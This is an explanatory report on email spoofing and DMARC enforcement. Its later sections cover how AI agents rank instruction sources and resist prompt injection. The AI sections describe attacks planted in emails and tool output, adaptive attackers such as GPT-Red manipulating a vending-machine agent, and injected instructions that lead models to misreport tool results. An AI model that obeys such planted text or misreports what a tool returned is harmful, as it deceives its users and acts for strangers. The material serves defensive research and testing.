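Some domain owners have good reason to keep their DMARC policy at "none". Legitimate messages sent through mailing lists often fail DMARC. This did little harm while few domain owners asked receivers to reject failing mail, but in April 2014 Yahoo published a reject policy for its domain, which millions of people used for personal mail.

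Suppose a Yahoo user posted to a hobby club's mailing list. The list's server sent copies to all the subscribers with the Yahoo address still in the From line, and receivers that followed Yahoo's policy rejected them. After repeated rejections, the list software could treat a subscriber's address as dead and cancel the subscription, even if that subscriber had no connection with Yahoo. Herr and Levine describe such cancellations as a known consequence of rejecting list mail. Durumeric and colleagues write that Yahoo's change led to many complaints and to malfunctioning services.

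The IETF catalogued these problems, and similar ones with forwarding addresses, in RFC 7960 in 2016. Yahoo kept its policy, and developers of mailing list software adapted. Some lists now put their own address in the From line. Others rewrite the author's address into a form such as alice=supplier.example@user.list.example, which belongs to the list's domain.

Herr and Levine describe these workarounds as far from ideal but firmly established. The rewritten message can pass DMARC, but for the list's domain, so software that looks for a pass for supplier.example won't find one, even if Alice wrote every word.

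Engineers have tried to solve this without changing the From line. The best-known attempt is the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), which the IETF published as an experimental protocol in 2019. The list's server checks Alice's message when it arrives, records the results, and signs that record before passing the message on. The final receiver can then see that the message passed DMARC before the list altered it. But a dishonest relay can record a pass that never happened, so each receiver has to decide which relays to trust. Hu and colleagues remarked in 2017 that ARC would give domain owners one more protocol to deploy. Herr and Levine report that neither ARC nor any other such method was widely used by May 2026.

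Under drafts for DKIM2, a successor to DKIM, every server that handles a message would sign it and record the address it was sending the message to. A server that changed the text would also record the change in a form that later servers could reverse. The final receiver could then remove a mailing list's footer and check the original signature itself, without relying on the list's report that the message had passed authentication. The benefit would again depend on lists and receivers adopting the new system.

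RFC 9989 advises against a reject policy for domains whose users post to mailing lists. For now, an owner who still wants one should first use "none" for at least a month, then "quarantine" for at least as long, and compare the results. The owner should then tell users not to post to lists, or warn them that their messages may not arrive.

Länge and colleagues instead advise every domain owner to aim for a reject policy. They judge policies by how well they stop forgery, assuming receivers apply them as written, and don't consider the disruption to mailing lists. A company like Alice's could follow both recommendations by sending invoices from a subdomain that it uses for nothing else, with a reject policy, and keeping a milder policy for the domain from which its staff write to lists.

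### What mandates changed

A government or a large receiver can impose consequences on a domain owner who does not act. The US Department of Homeland Security did this to federal civilian agencies in October 2017 with Binding Operational Directive 18-01, which gave them 90 days to publish a DMARC entry and a year to reach a reject policy.

*The Coverage Gap* (2026) compares Chile with countries that have mandated email authentication, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Denmark. It reports adoption above 95% in those countries after their mandates. In Chile, where government guidance on email authentication is voluntary, the best public estimate for government domains is about 12%. The comparison lacks figures from before the mandates, and Chile's government differs from the others in ways besides its email rules. Still, no broad sample of commercial domains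 has come close to 95%, so it seems unlikely that government agencies would have reached that level without a mandate.

Companies set the rules that affected the most domains. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to their users would need SPF, DKIM and a valid DMARC entry. The requirements took effect in stages during 2024, and Microsoft introduced similar ones in May 2025. Proofpoint (2025) describes a period of "soft enforcement", meant to avoid blocking legitimate mail by accident, before Google became stricter in November 2025.

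The rules added a separate penalty for having no entry, without changing V, L or C in the formula above. An owner could avoid the penalty by publishing the policy "none". Microsoft recommends "reject", but all three companies accept "none".

DMARC adoption grew faster in 2024, as one would expect from such rules. In EasyDMARC's sample, the share of domains with a valid entry rose from 29.1% in 2023 to 47.7% in 2025. Red Sift's *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance* counted 2.32 million more domains with DMARC, out of 72.85 million domains, between February and December 2024, more than double the growth rate in the same period of 2023. Berezin also sees a step in the adoption curve in 2024.

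The number of domains enforcing DMARC also grew, but no faster than the number publishing a DMARC record. DMARC Report (2026), repeating EasyDMARC's numbers, gives 233,249 domains with a policy of quarantine or reject in 2023 and 411,935 in early 2026. If the sample was the same size in both years, about 44% of domains with a DMARC record had one of these policies each time. Berezin found that this share fell slightly in the month before the July 2026 snapshot.

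It is harder to say how much of the growth the rules caused, because DMARC was already spreading before 2024 and no comparable group of domains was exempt. Two surveys of senders give some support, though companies that sell email services ran both. In one, described in MediaPost's *Discovering DMARC*, 77% of those who had adopted DMARC in the past year said that Google and Yahoo had influenced them, directly or indirectly. In the other, reported in Mailgun's *The year of Yahooglesoft*, about half of the senders who knew of the rules had changed something in response, and 79% of that half had updated their authentication. The timing and size of the jump also point to the rules as a major cause, as does the number of owners who stopped at the minimum.

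Microsoft's contribution is less clear. EasyDMARC's figure rose by only 4.4 points between 2025 and early 2026, much less than in the first jump. Many of the senders Microsoft affected had probably already complied to reach Gmail.

Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65% drop, according to Google figures relayed by the vendor AutoSPF. Forgery didn't necessarily fall by the same amount, because a spammer who sets up SPF and DKIM for their own domain also drops out of the unauthenticated total.

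The DMARC requirement also applies only to senders above the daily threshold. A supplier that emails a few dozen invoices a day is well below it, so the supplier has much less reason to publish a DMARC entry than shops and newsletters that send in bulk.

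## Why did spoofed email persist after these checks were in place?

If supplier.example has a reject policy and the user's mail server runs all three checks, a stranger should not be able to get an email that claims to be from alice@supplier.example into the user's inbox. Deceptive mail still gets through in four ways, and wider adoption of DMARC will block only one of them.

| Kind of deception | Why it works | Usual DMARC result |
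|---|---|---|
| Unenforced checks | The domain has no strict policy, or the receiver doesn't act on it | None or fail |
| Inconsistent checks | Two programs disagree about who sent the message | None, or a pass it should not get |
| Unchecked names | The reader trusts a display name or a lookalike domain | Pass, for the stranger's own domain |
| Real accounts and services | The attacker sends through a system that the domain's owner has authorized | Pass |

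### Missing or unenforced checks

In *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks*, Hu and Wang (2018) tested how 35 popular email services handled forged mail in the winter of 2017–18. They opened an account at each service and sent each account 1,500 messages from their own server, with sender addresses at 30 well-known domains. Ten of these domains had no SPF, DKIM or DMARC entries, ten had entries with a lenient policy, and ten had a policy of rejecting mail that failed the checks. Most messages had harmless content so that spam filters would have little to react to except the forged address.

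At least one forgery reached the inbox at 34 of the 35 services. The four services that ran none of the checks let in 94.2% of the forgeries. Services that ran SPF, DKIM and DMARC let in 39.0%, and those that ran SPF or DKIM but not DMARC let in 39.3%, so at first sight DMARC made no difference.

But those averages include forgeries of domains that had no strict policy to apply. Where there was a strict policy, it made a large difference. The 16 services that checked DMARC let in, on average, about 60% of forgeries when the forged domain had no entries and about one in eight when it had a reject policy. Ten of the 16 let in no forgeries of domains with a reject policy. Gmail delivered 93% of the forgeries of unprotected domains to the inbox and none of those of domains with a reject policy. Fastmail ran the same checks but still delivered 64% of the forgeries that the domain owners had asked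 it to reject.

Only nine of the 35 services ever warned the recipient about a forged message, and only four of the 28 mobile apps did. When the forged address belonged to one of the recipient's contacts, 25 services made the forgery more convincing by showing that contact's photo, details or earlier messages next to it. An agent's software could make the same mistake by looking up Alice's record from the address in the From line and giving the model her payment history along with a stranger's invoice.

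Hu and Wang also tested whether warnings help by sending a mock phishing email to 488 people who didn't know it was part of an experiment. Among those who opened the email, a warning reduced the share who clicked the link from 48.9% to 37.2%.

The large services soon became stricter. About two years later, Shen, Wang and colleagues repeated the test on 30 services, many of them the same ones (*Weak Links in Authentication Chains*, 2020). Of these, 23 rejected mail that failed SPF or DMARC, and the other seven put it in the spam folder. Most of the weaknesses the earlier study had found were gone.

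Domain owners were slower to change. In May 2024 the FBI, the US State Department and the National Security Agency issued an advisory, *North Korean Actors Exploit Weak DMARC Security Policies to Mask Spearphishing Efforts*, about Kimsuky, a hacking group that works for North Korean military intelligence. The group was emailing foreign policy experts in the name of real journalists and academics, exploiting domains that had no DMARC policy or the policy "none". It wanted information more than money, and it chose its targets individually instead of sending mail in bulk. The agencies asked domain owners to change their policy to quarantine or reject, but most of the popular domains in Chenard's scan still had neither policy in August 2026.

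### Programs that read the same message differently

The receiving server selects which address to verify, while a mail program, often made by another company, selects which address to show. In an ordinary message, both use the same address. If the message is malformed or ambiguous, the server may verify a stranger's domain while the mail program displays Alice's address, so a message she never sent looks to the recipient like a verified message from her.

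Chen, Paxson and Jiang (2020), in *Composition Kills*, looked for disagreements of this sort at 10 email services and in 19 mail programs. They assumed that the domain owner had set up all three checks correctly and that the receiver rejected everything that failed. Even so, they found 18 ways to make a forgery look authentic, which fall into three groups:

- **Disagreements inside the server.** One component verifies a domain, and another treats the result as if it applied to a different domain. Six of the ten services had flaws like this.
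- **Disagreements between the server and the mail program.** The two take different addresses to be the sender's. All ten services were vulnerable.
- **Misuse of genuine signatures.** The attacker starts from a message with a valid signature and adds misleading material that the signature doesn't cover. All ten were vulnerable to this too.

Many of these flaws come from features that are harmless on their own. The standards leave some details open, and developers have long designed their software to accept slightly malformed mail so that legitimate messages get through. Mail.ru, a Russian provider, told Chen and colleagues that it could not yet block ambiguous addresses because too many legitimate messages had unusual headers.

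The researchers suggest that the server should pass the address it has verified directly to the mail program, so that the program doesn't have to interpret the message again. Some servers already record their results in a header, but an attacker can forge that header too. Similarly, the software around an agent's model should get the verified domain from its own mail server as a separate value. If the model has to work out the sender from the text of the message, it may identify a different sender from the one the server verified.

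Shen and colleagues looked for weaknesses in how email is sent, received, forwarded and displayed. They tested 30 services and 23 mail programs with 14 types of attack, and counted an attack as successful only if it worked all three times they tried it. Every service and every program was vulnerable to at least one type. By then most services had fixed the individual flaws that could defeat SPF, DKIM and DMARC at once, but the researchers could still combine smaller flaws at different companies. In one test, a message forged to look as if it came from an Alibaba Cloud domain passed all three checks at Gmail, because Alibaba's forwarding service had signed mail it had not verified. Alibaba replied that the DKIM standard suggests signing forwarded mail.

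Forwarding makes spoofing harder to prevent because the final recipient relies on the forwarding company to be careful. *Forward Pass* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2023) examined forwarding at 16 email providers and four mailing list services. The most serious problem it found arises because SPF assumes that a list of an organisation's mail servers identifies that organisation. This worked when engineers designed SPF, because organisations usually ran their own servers. Many now use a large provider such as Microsoft, and their SPF entries authorize servers that the provider's other customers also use. The provider is supposed to stop one customer from sending email as another, but at six providers the forwarding feature could be used to bypass that safeguard.

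An outsider could therefore have forged mail from more than 12% of the 100,000 most popular domains and 32% of US .gov domains. A reject policy usually didn't help, because the forged messages passed DMARC. Liu and colleagues sent such messages only to their own accounts and reported the flaws to the providers. They point out that a careless forwarder puts other companies' users at risk rather than its own, so it has little reason to take more care. The same problem slowed the publication of SPF entries.

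In all three studies on inconsistent checks, the researchers reported their findings to the companies. The table gives some of the responses they had received by the time each study came out.

| Study | Fixed at least some of the flaws | Did not fix them |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Gmail, Zoho | Microsoft (considered the threat social engineering), Yahoo (took the report for a DNS problem) |
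| Shen and colleagues | iCloud | Yahoo (saw no immediate risk), Outlook and Mail.ru (said they followed the standards) |
| Liu and colleagues | Gmail, Zoho, Hushmail, iCloud, Microsoft | Mail2World (tried spam filters, which did not solve it), Runbox (did not regard the flaws as vulnerabilities) |

Newer studies have found more flaws of the same kind. In August 2025, *Email Spoofing with SMTP Smuggling*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, described a weakness that had been public since 2023. The weakness lets someone with a free email account send mail as a reputable domain and get past SPF and DMARC. The researchers found that 19 public email services and 1,577 private ones were still vulnerable to it or to a variant. In October 2026, *Split Alignment*, by Hamza, Jonker and colleagues, described critical bugs in how four major email services carried out the DMARC check. Several of the four had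 already fixed them.

Large providers fix many of the flaws that researchers report, but the underlying cause remains because email still passes through software from many independent developers. The revised DMARC standard also doesn't cover messages with no author domain or more than one, and Herr and Levine warn receivers that attackers may create such messages deliberately to avoid the check. An agent's software should treat these messages as unauthenticated, even if the displayed address looks plausible.

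### Names that DMARC doesn't check

The lookalike message passes DMARC even when everyone's software works correctly, because the stranger owns suppliers.example. It deceives the user because that name resembles the one they know.

*Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (Veit, Mossano and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 ways to mislead a reader about the sender. Only one is plain forgery of somebody else's address, which DMARC was meant to stop. In most of the others, the sender either uses a domain they control and makes it hard to notice, or relies on the reader to look only at the display name. The catalogue doesn't measure how often each technique succeeds, so it can't show which matter most in practice.

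A domain owner can do little about this. Alice's company can say which servers may use supplier.example, but it can't forbid strangers to register similar names. The recipient's side has to compare the sender's domain with the one it expects.

Software should be better than people at this comparison. A busy accountant can easily miss the extra "s" in suppliers.example. A program that compares the verified domain with a stored copy of supplier.example will detect the difference every time, as long as the stored copy came from a reliable source, such as a signed contract. The software loses that advantage if it takes the domain from the latest invoice or relies on a language model to judge whether the sender looks right.

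### Real accounts and services in the wrong hands

An intruder in Alice's mailbox doesn't have to forge anything. Three of the four messages in the running example are deceptive, and only one of them fails DMARC:

| Message | Domain in the From line | Domain that SPF or DKIM verifies | DMARC | Kind of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged address | supplier.example | None, or the stranger's own | Fail | Works only if nobody enforces the policy |
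| Lookalike domain | suppliers.example | suppliers.example | Pass | Unchecked name |
| Hijacked mailbox | supplier.example | supplier.example | Pass | Real account |

Stricter policies and better software will not stop mail from a hijacked mailbox from passing these checks, because it comes from the company's genuine domain. The company can make the account harder to break into, but the recipient still has to judge the request itself.

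Attackers can also get a legitimate service to send their text without breaking into anything. Veit and colleagues give the example of file-sharing services that let a user add a personal note to an invitation. The service sends the invitation from its own servers, so the email passes DMARC even though a stranger may have written the note. Similarly, a stranger wrote part of the bank's records in the Bunq test.

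The EchoSpoofing campaign, which the security company Guardio Labs described in July 2024, used a relay, a server that passes on mail for other systems. Many large companies send their outgoing mail through servers run by Proofpoint, which add the company's DKIM signature. Some of these companies had settings that accepted mail from any organisation's Microsoft 365 account instead of only their own. Spammers used this to send fraudulent mail in the name of Disney, IBM, Nike, Coca-Cola and others, with valid signatures from the companies' real domains.

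Guardio estimated an average of three million messages a day, with a peak of 14 million. Proofpoint responded by making it easier for customers to specify which Microsoft 365 organisations may use their relay, and by refusing all others by default. Until a customer's settings changed, recipients could not tell from SPF, DKIM or DMARC that the mail was fraudulent.

Domain owners sometimes forget to remove authorization for machines they no longer use. Suppose Alice's company once rented a cloud server to send newsletters from news.supplier.example, then gave up the server but left its IP address in the subdomain's SPF entry. If a stranger later gets the same address from the cloud company, their mail passes SPF for news.supplier.example and, under relaxed alignment, can pass DMARC as mail from alice@supplier.example.

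Hamza and colleagues collected 34.6 million subdomains belonging to 3.2 million organisational domains, all with DMARC entries, and found 528,000 subdomains with a vulnerable entry. About 493,000 of them authorized cloud addresses that an outsider might obtain, and 35,000 authorized every address on the internet, usually through a small mistake in the entry. Only 11 had a compromised DKIM key.

These weak entries belonged to about 81,000 organisations. Some 79,000 of those, roughly 2.5% of the organisations in the sample, used relaxed alignment, so one bad entry exposed the main domain as well. The study counts opportunities for forgery and doesn't show how many of them criminals have used.

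Domain owners have had little encouragement to choose strict alignment. Hamza and colleagues read the instructions that 11 email services give their customers. Four recommended relaxed alignment, six made no recommendation, and Google called relaxed alignment sufficient in most cases. The services have a practical reason not to recommend strict alignment, because they often put a subdomain on the envelope so that failure notices come back to them. Under strict alignment, SPF for that subdomain doesn't count towards a DMARC pass.

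The researchers propose split alignment, which makes DMARC depend on DKIM alone. The domain owner chooses strict alignment, publishes an SPF entry for the main domain that authorizes no machines, and moves the real list of machines to a subdomain used only on the envelope. Spam filters can still use the SPF result, but it can no longer produce a DMARC pass for the main domain. However, a genuine message fails DMARC if its signature breaks in transit. As a smaller remedy, Herr and Levine suggest marking a doubtful group of machines as neutral in the SPF entry, so that mail from them can't pass DMARC through SPF.

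Split alignment would not have stopped EchoSpoofing, because Proofpoint's servers added valid DKIM signatures, and it does nothing about Alice's hijacked mailbox.

### How much did enforcement help?

The studies in this section set out to find failures, so they can make the checks look less useful than they are. Enforcement works well against direct forgery of a protected domain, as the repeat test on 30 services showed. To get a forgery past these services, later researchers had to exploit something else, such as an ambiguous message, a forwarder with lax checks or a forgotten server. Companies can fix each of these problems once they know about it.

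This evidence comes mostly from large public email services, which have security teams and receive researchers' reports. It is weaker evidence about companies that run their own mail servers. Wang and colleagues found 1,577 private services vulnerable to a known flaw, which suggests that smaller operators take longer to fix known flaws.

It is harder to tell whether enforcement has reduced fraud. The most quoted figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims. It uses the term "business email compromise" for scams in which criminals email someone, often posing as a supplier or an executive, to trick them into transferring money. It recorded 21,489 such complaints and losses of about $2.9 billion for 2023. For 2024, there were 21,442 complaints and losses of about $2.8 billion, or roughly $129,000 per complaint.

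The number of complaints hardly changed while DMARC was spreading quickly, but that doesn't mean DMARC failed. DMARC is meant to stop only forged addresses, and the FBI's category also includes lookalike domains and hijacked mailboxes. Even if DMARC had blocked every forged address, the total could have stayed the same if criminals had switched to lookalike domains.

The FBI's totals also depend on how many victims come forward and on a few very large payments. They leave out much of the harm from spoofing, because a forged email that steals a password or carries malware may never lead to a fraudulent transfer. To isolate the effect of DMARC, the FBI would need to record the domain each fraudulent message came from and whether the message passed DMARC.

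## How are models taught whose instructions to follow, and how often do they obey the right one?

An email that has passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC still reaches the model as text in its input. A role tag marks it as tool output, and the model's training determines how much influence such text has. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on whose instructions a model should follow, and researchers have measured how often models obey such rules.

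### The rules for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. It sorts instructions into levels of authority, and in a conflict the higher level prevails. The October 2025 version has these levels, from the top:

| Level | Where the instruction comes from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or through system messages |
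| Developer | The operator |
| User | The person using the product |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context can override |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, attachments, images and the model's own earlier messages |

An email that an agent fetches is tool output, so it has no authority. Quoted text has no authority either, even in the operator's own message. An operator who wants a model to classify customers' comments should therefore put each comment in quotation marks, a structured format such as JSON, or a block marked as untrusted. OpenAI warns that otherwise it may be extremely difficult for the model to distinguish the customer's instructions from the operator's.

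Agents often have to act on documents, so an operator or user can give a text some authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's operator tells a customer service agent to adapt its style to preferences written by the customer. The customer asks in that text for a phrase of thanks at the end of each reply and for shipping discounts on demand. The agent should add the thanks but refuse the discounts, because the operator gave the text authority only over style.

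Users can also give authority to text without saying so. For example, someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature expects it to follow the project's README file. OpenAI wants the model to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow clearly intended, low-risk ones. If an instruction may be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. It should also consider where the text came from, trusting an instruction file in the project's own directory more than a stray file in a downloads folder, and not trusting a random web page at all.

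Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on numbered levels. It says Claude should treat an operator roughly like a fairly trusted employer, and a user like a fairly trusted adult member of the public. Documents, search results and tool output do not have this authority. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, for example, Claude should not simply carry them out. It should take into account that the email contains them when deciding how to act on the guidance of its operator and user.

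The constitution also covers channels, the routes by which text reaches the model. Claude should trust a channel only as far as its security justifies, which depends partly on who can write to it, and should never assume that a channel is completely secure. If another agent passes on an approval that it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as only a report that somebody approved.

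### One email under both sets of rules

Suppose Alice's invoice also asks for the user's customer list. Under both sets of rules, the agent should pay the bill but not send the list. OpenAI's reason would be that tool output has only the authority the user gave it. Anthropic's would be that Alice is not one of the parties Claude works for. If the invoice names a new bank account, the agent should ask the user first under OpenAI's rule about serious side effects. Anthropic's rule about channels also favours caution, since anyone can write to an inbox.

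The case is harder if the user pastes the email into the chat without quotation marks, because its position then gives it the user's authority. In a similar example from OpenAI, a user pastes in an article about productivity that ends with a request to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward them. The model should help with the article, point out the odd request and ask whether the user meant it. More generally, it should try to infer where pasted text begins and ends, and treat that text as if it were quoted. Under the constitution, an email that a user shares remains a third party's text, which leads to much the same behaviour.

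Both companies assign authority mainly by where text appears in the conversation. This helps against planted instructions, but it doesn't authenticate the sender. All four messages that appear to be from Alice reach the model as tool output, so the genuine invoice and the forgeries have the same authority.

A text's place in the order of authority also depends on the software around the model. OpenAI notes that the application sets each message's role, and that the user role also serves as a catch-all for data the developer wants to supply. If an operator's software puts incoming mail in that role, a stranger's words will carry the user's authority. The model can't check whether a message's role matches its source. When developers use OpenAI's programming interface, the model can't even determine whether there is a user distinct from the developer.

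OpenAI's Model Spec partly describes behavior the company is still working toward. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that it usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' actual behavior, and that its production models don't yet fully follow it. One reason is that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

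### How developers train a model to rank its sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of training a model to rank instructions by their source, with the system message first, then the user message, then tool output. OpenAI later added the developer's message between the system and user messages.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a rule about sets of responses. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy source i, counting down from the highest rank. Then

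Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Suppose the operator forbids payments above $10,000 without a manager's approval, and the user asks the agent to pay Alice's invoice for $12,000. The agent can satisfy both by getting approval before paying. If an email demands payment without approval, the agent ignores that demand because it can't meet it without breaking the operator's rule.

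But if the email asks for the customer list instead, an agent could get approval, pay the invoice and send the list. That would follow the instructions from all three sources, so the formula, taken literally, would allow it. A ranking settles conflicts between instructions but doesn't determine whether a source is authorised to add a task of its own. The Model Spec covers authorisation separately, by giving tool output no authority unless someone delegates it.

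To teach a ranking, developers need many conflicts for which they know the right answer. Each task in Guo and colleagues' dataset, which OpenAI released in March 2026, has three parts:

- **A high-ranked instruction**, for example never to reveal a certain PIN.
- **An empty slot** for a lower-ranked message that will conflict with it.
- **A short Python program** that grades the response, for example by checking whether it contains the PIN.

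The researchers graded with programs because a model in training can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a language model judge. They also kept the tasks easy, so that a failure would usually mean the model had followed the wrong source and not that the task was too hard.

A second language model, the attacker, fills the slot with a message meant to make the first model break the high-ranked instruction. The attacker reads the instruction, drafts a message, sees how the first model's response scored and revises the draft. When it stops or runs out of tries, the first model answers the final version several times, and reinforcement learning makes the responses that passed more likely in future. As the first model improves, the attacker has to find harder messages.

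A model could score well on such tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues added tasks in which refusal counts as failure. In one, the high-ranked message gives a password and states that it is not confidential, and the attacker rewrites a harmless request to make it look forbidden. When the researchers left these tasks out, the model's average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but its score on tests for needless refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness in safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

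Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on the full dataset. Its average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. It improved from 83% to 95% on one set of conflicts between developers and users, but stayed at 86% when a system message conflicted with a developer message. When its system message included a written safety policy, the model behaved unsafely in 0.7% of cases, down from 6.6% before training.

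The training left scores in science and mathematics steady but modestly lowered two other measures. The share of chat comparisons that the model won against an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how well users like its style fell from 46% to 40%.

The researchers also ran two tests of the model's resistance to prompt injection. On OpenAI's fixed set of attacks on agents, its score rose from 44% to 100%. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, it rose only from 88% to 91%. The perfect score shows that the model resists the attacks in OpenAI's set, but it is weaker evidence that the model resists attacks in general.

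### Models obey operators more reliably than they ignore strangers

An agent that reads email needs to resist instructions in tool output, but many models do this less reliably than they follow an operator's rules. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. In each conflict, either the user asks for something the operator has forbidden, or text returned by a tool contains instructions that would change how the model carries out the user's request.

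Some of the tests simulate workplaces where an agent writes code, serves shoppers or handles health support tickets. The researchers plant an instruction in text that the agent has to read to do its job. Each percentage below is the share of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-ranked instruction, with different types of requirement weighted equally.

| Model | Operator against user | User against tool output |
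|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Models that do well on conflicts with users tend to do well on conflicts with tool output too. Grok 4.20 is an exception, since it is almost as reliable as Claude Opus 4.6 on conflicts with users but clearly less reliable on conflicts with tool output. Models with downloadable weights averaged 55.5% on conflicts with tool output, against 79.3% for closed models. Gemma 4 31B, whose weights Google has released, shows that models with downloadable weights don't have to score lower.

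The average also depends on the type of planted instruction. When conflicting instructions appeared in tool output, models kept to restrictions on disclosing information 80.3% of the time, but to requirements about the language and format of the reply only 49.8% of the time. When the planted instruction was to misreport what the tool had returned, they resisted in 45.4% of cases. The hidden text that Barracuda reported in October had a similar purpose. An agent that refuses to send a stranger the customer list might still tell the user that a forged invoice is urgent and legitimate.

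McCauley and colleagues chose planted instructions that are mostly harmless in themselves, to distinguish models' adherence to the ranking from their general tendency to avoid harm. A model may therefore resist an openly harmful request more often than these figures suggest.

The models that resisted usually still did the user's task rather than refusing to work. The researchers checked 10,000 responses that had passed the tests with tool output and found that 79% completed the task fully and another 17% completed most of it. On tasks without any conflict, the models succeeded more than 96% of the time.

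An operator can help by using the standing rules to warn the model about tool output. A detailed warning raised the average from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 went from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Nova 2 Lite, an Amazon model that started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2%. Operators therefore need to test a warning on the model they use.

McCauley and colleagues add that some tool output deserves authority. An operator might require the agent to obey an authenticated permission checker, a program that decides whether a user may do something. The checker's authority comes from the operator's policy, so a document that merely claims to contain the checker's decision doesn't gain authority by appearing in tool output. An operator could likewise set a policy that gives weight to a sender's domain that the mail server has verified.

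### Why fixed tests overstate safety

The planted instructions in IH-Benchmark come from templates that stay the same whichever model is being tested, but a real attacker can change an attack that fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of these defences had originally shown attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

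Guo and colleagues also paid 127 remote workers to attack their model on tasks like those in the dataset and to keep refining their attempts. Workers who succeeded against the same target split a bounty, usually $510, which gave them a reason to persist with hard targets and keep their methods to themselves. In the last row of the table, a second copy of the model also checked each response, and an attack counted as a failure if the copy detected the violation.

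| Target | Average attempts per task | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks on which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini after training | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| The same, with a monitor | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

The training helped, since people tried harder against the trained model and succeeded less often. But the same model had scored 100% on OpenAI's fixed set of injections. The two tests used different tasks, so the gap isn't an exact measure of how much attackers gain by adapting. The attack rate also depends heavily on how success is counted. In the table, it was 0.4% per attempt but 11.7% per task, because the attackers could keep trying.

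The researchers also trained a language model to attack a frozen copy of the trained model. The attacker's success rate started low and rose during training, but more slowly when the monitor was in place. The monitor added little protection against fixed attacks, so an operator who tested only against those might have left it out.

If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

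1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, raised the chance of success, but by less than this formula predicts. According to VentureBeat, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. The formula predicts 86% without safeguards after only ten attempts. The gap probably arose because some test cases were easy to attack and others resisted every attempt. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

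The same model followed the user's request in every IH-Benchmark conflict with tool output. The two tests differed in both settings and attacks, but an operator who had seen only the perfect score would have had no warning of the other result.

### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI has responded by training its models against an attacker that adapts. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent. OpenAI then presented a more powerful attacker, a language model called GPT-Red, in *GPT-Red* (July 2026).

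OpenAI trained GPT-Red together with a group of defending models. Each training scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email or part of a web page, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when the attack succeeds. A defender earns one when it resists the attack and still finishes its original task, so it gains nothing by refusing to work. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

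To test whether GPT-Red could do more than beat its training partners, OpenAI ran it on scenarios it had not trained on, taken from an earlier attack competition. It found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers. Testing with those people alone would have made GPT-5.1 look much safer than it was.

GPT-Red also attacked a working system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then used what it found on the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. An attacker who emails a payment agent may see little of how the agent reacts, but this experiment suggests that practising on a good simulation can make up for that.

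OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, it failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning had succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and now succeeded less than 10% of the time. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals.

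Instructions in third-party content remained harder for models to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and about 3% of the time against the two other GPT-5.6 models. Against Sol, indirect attacks succeeded roughly 75 times as often as direct ones. The direct and indirect attacks aren't matched, but the difference is in the same direction as the gap in IH-Benchmark.

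GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, and 99.99% of direct ones, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models score nearly perfectly on them.

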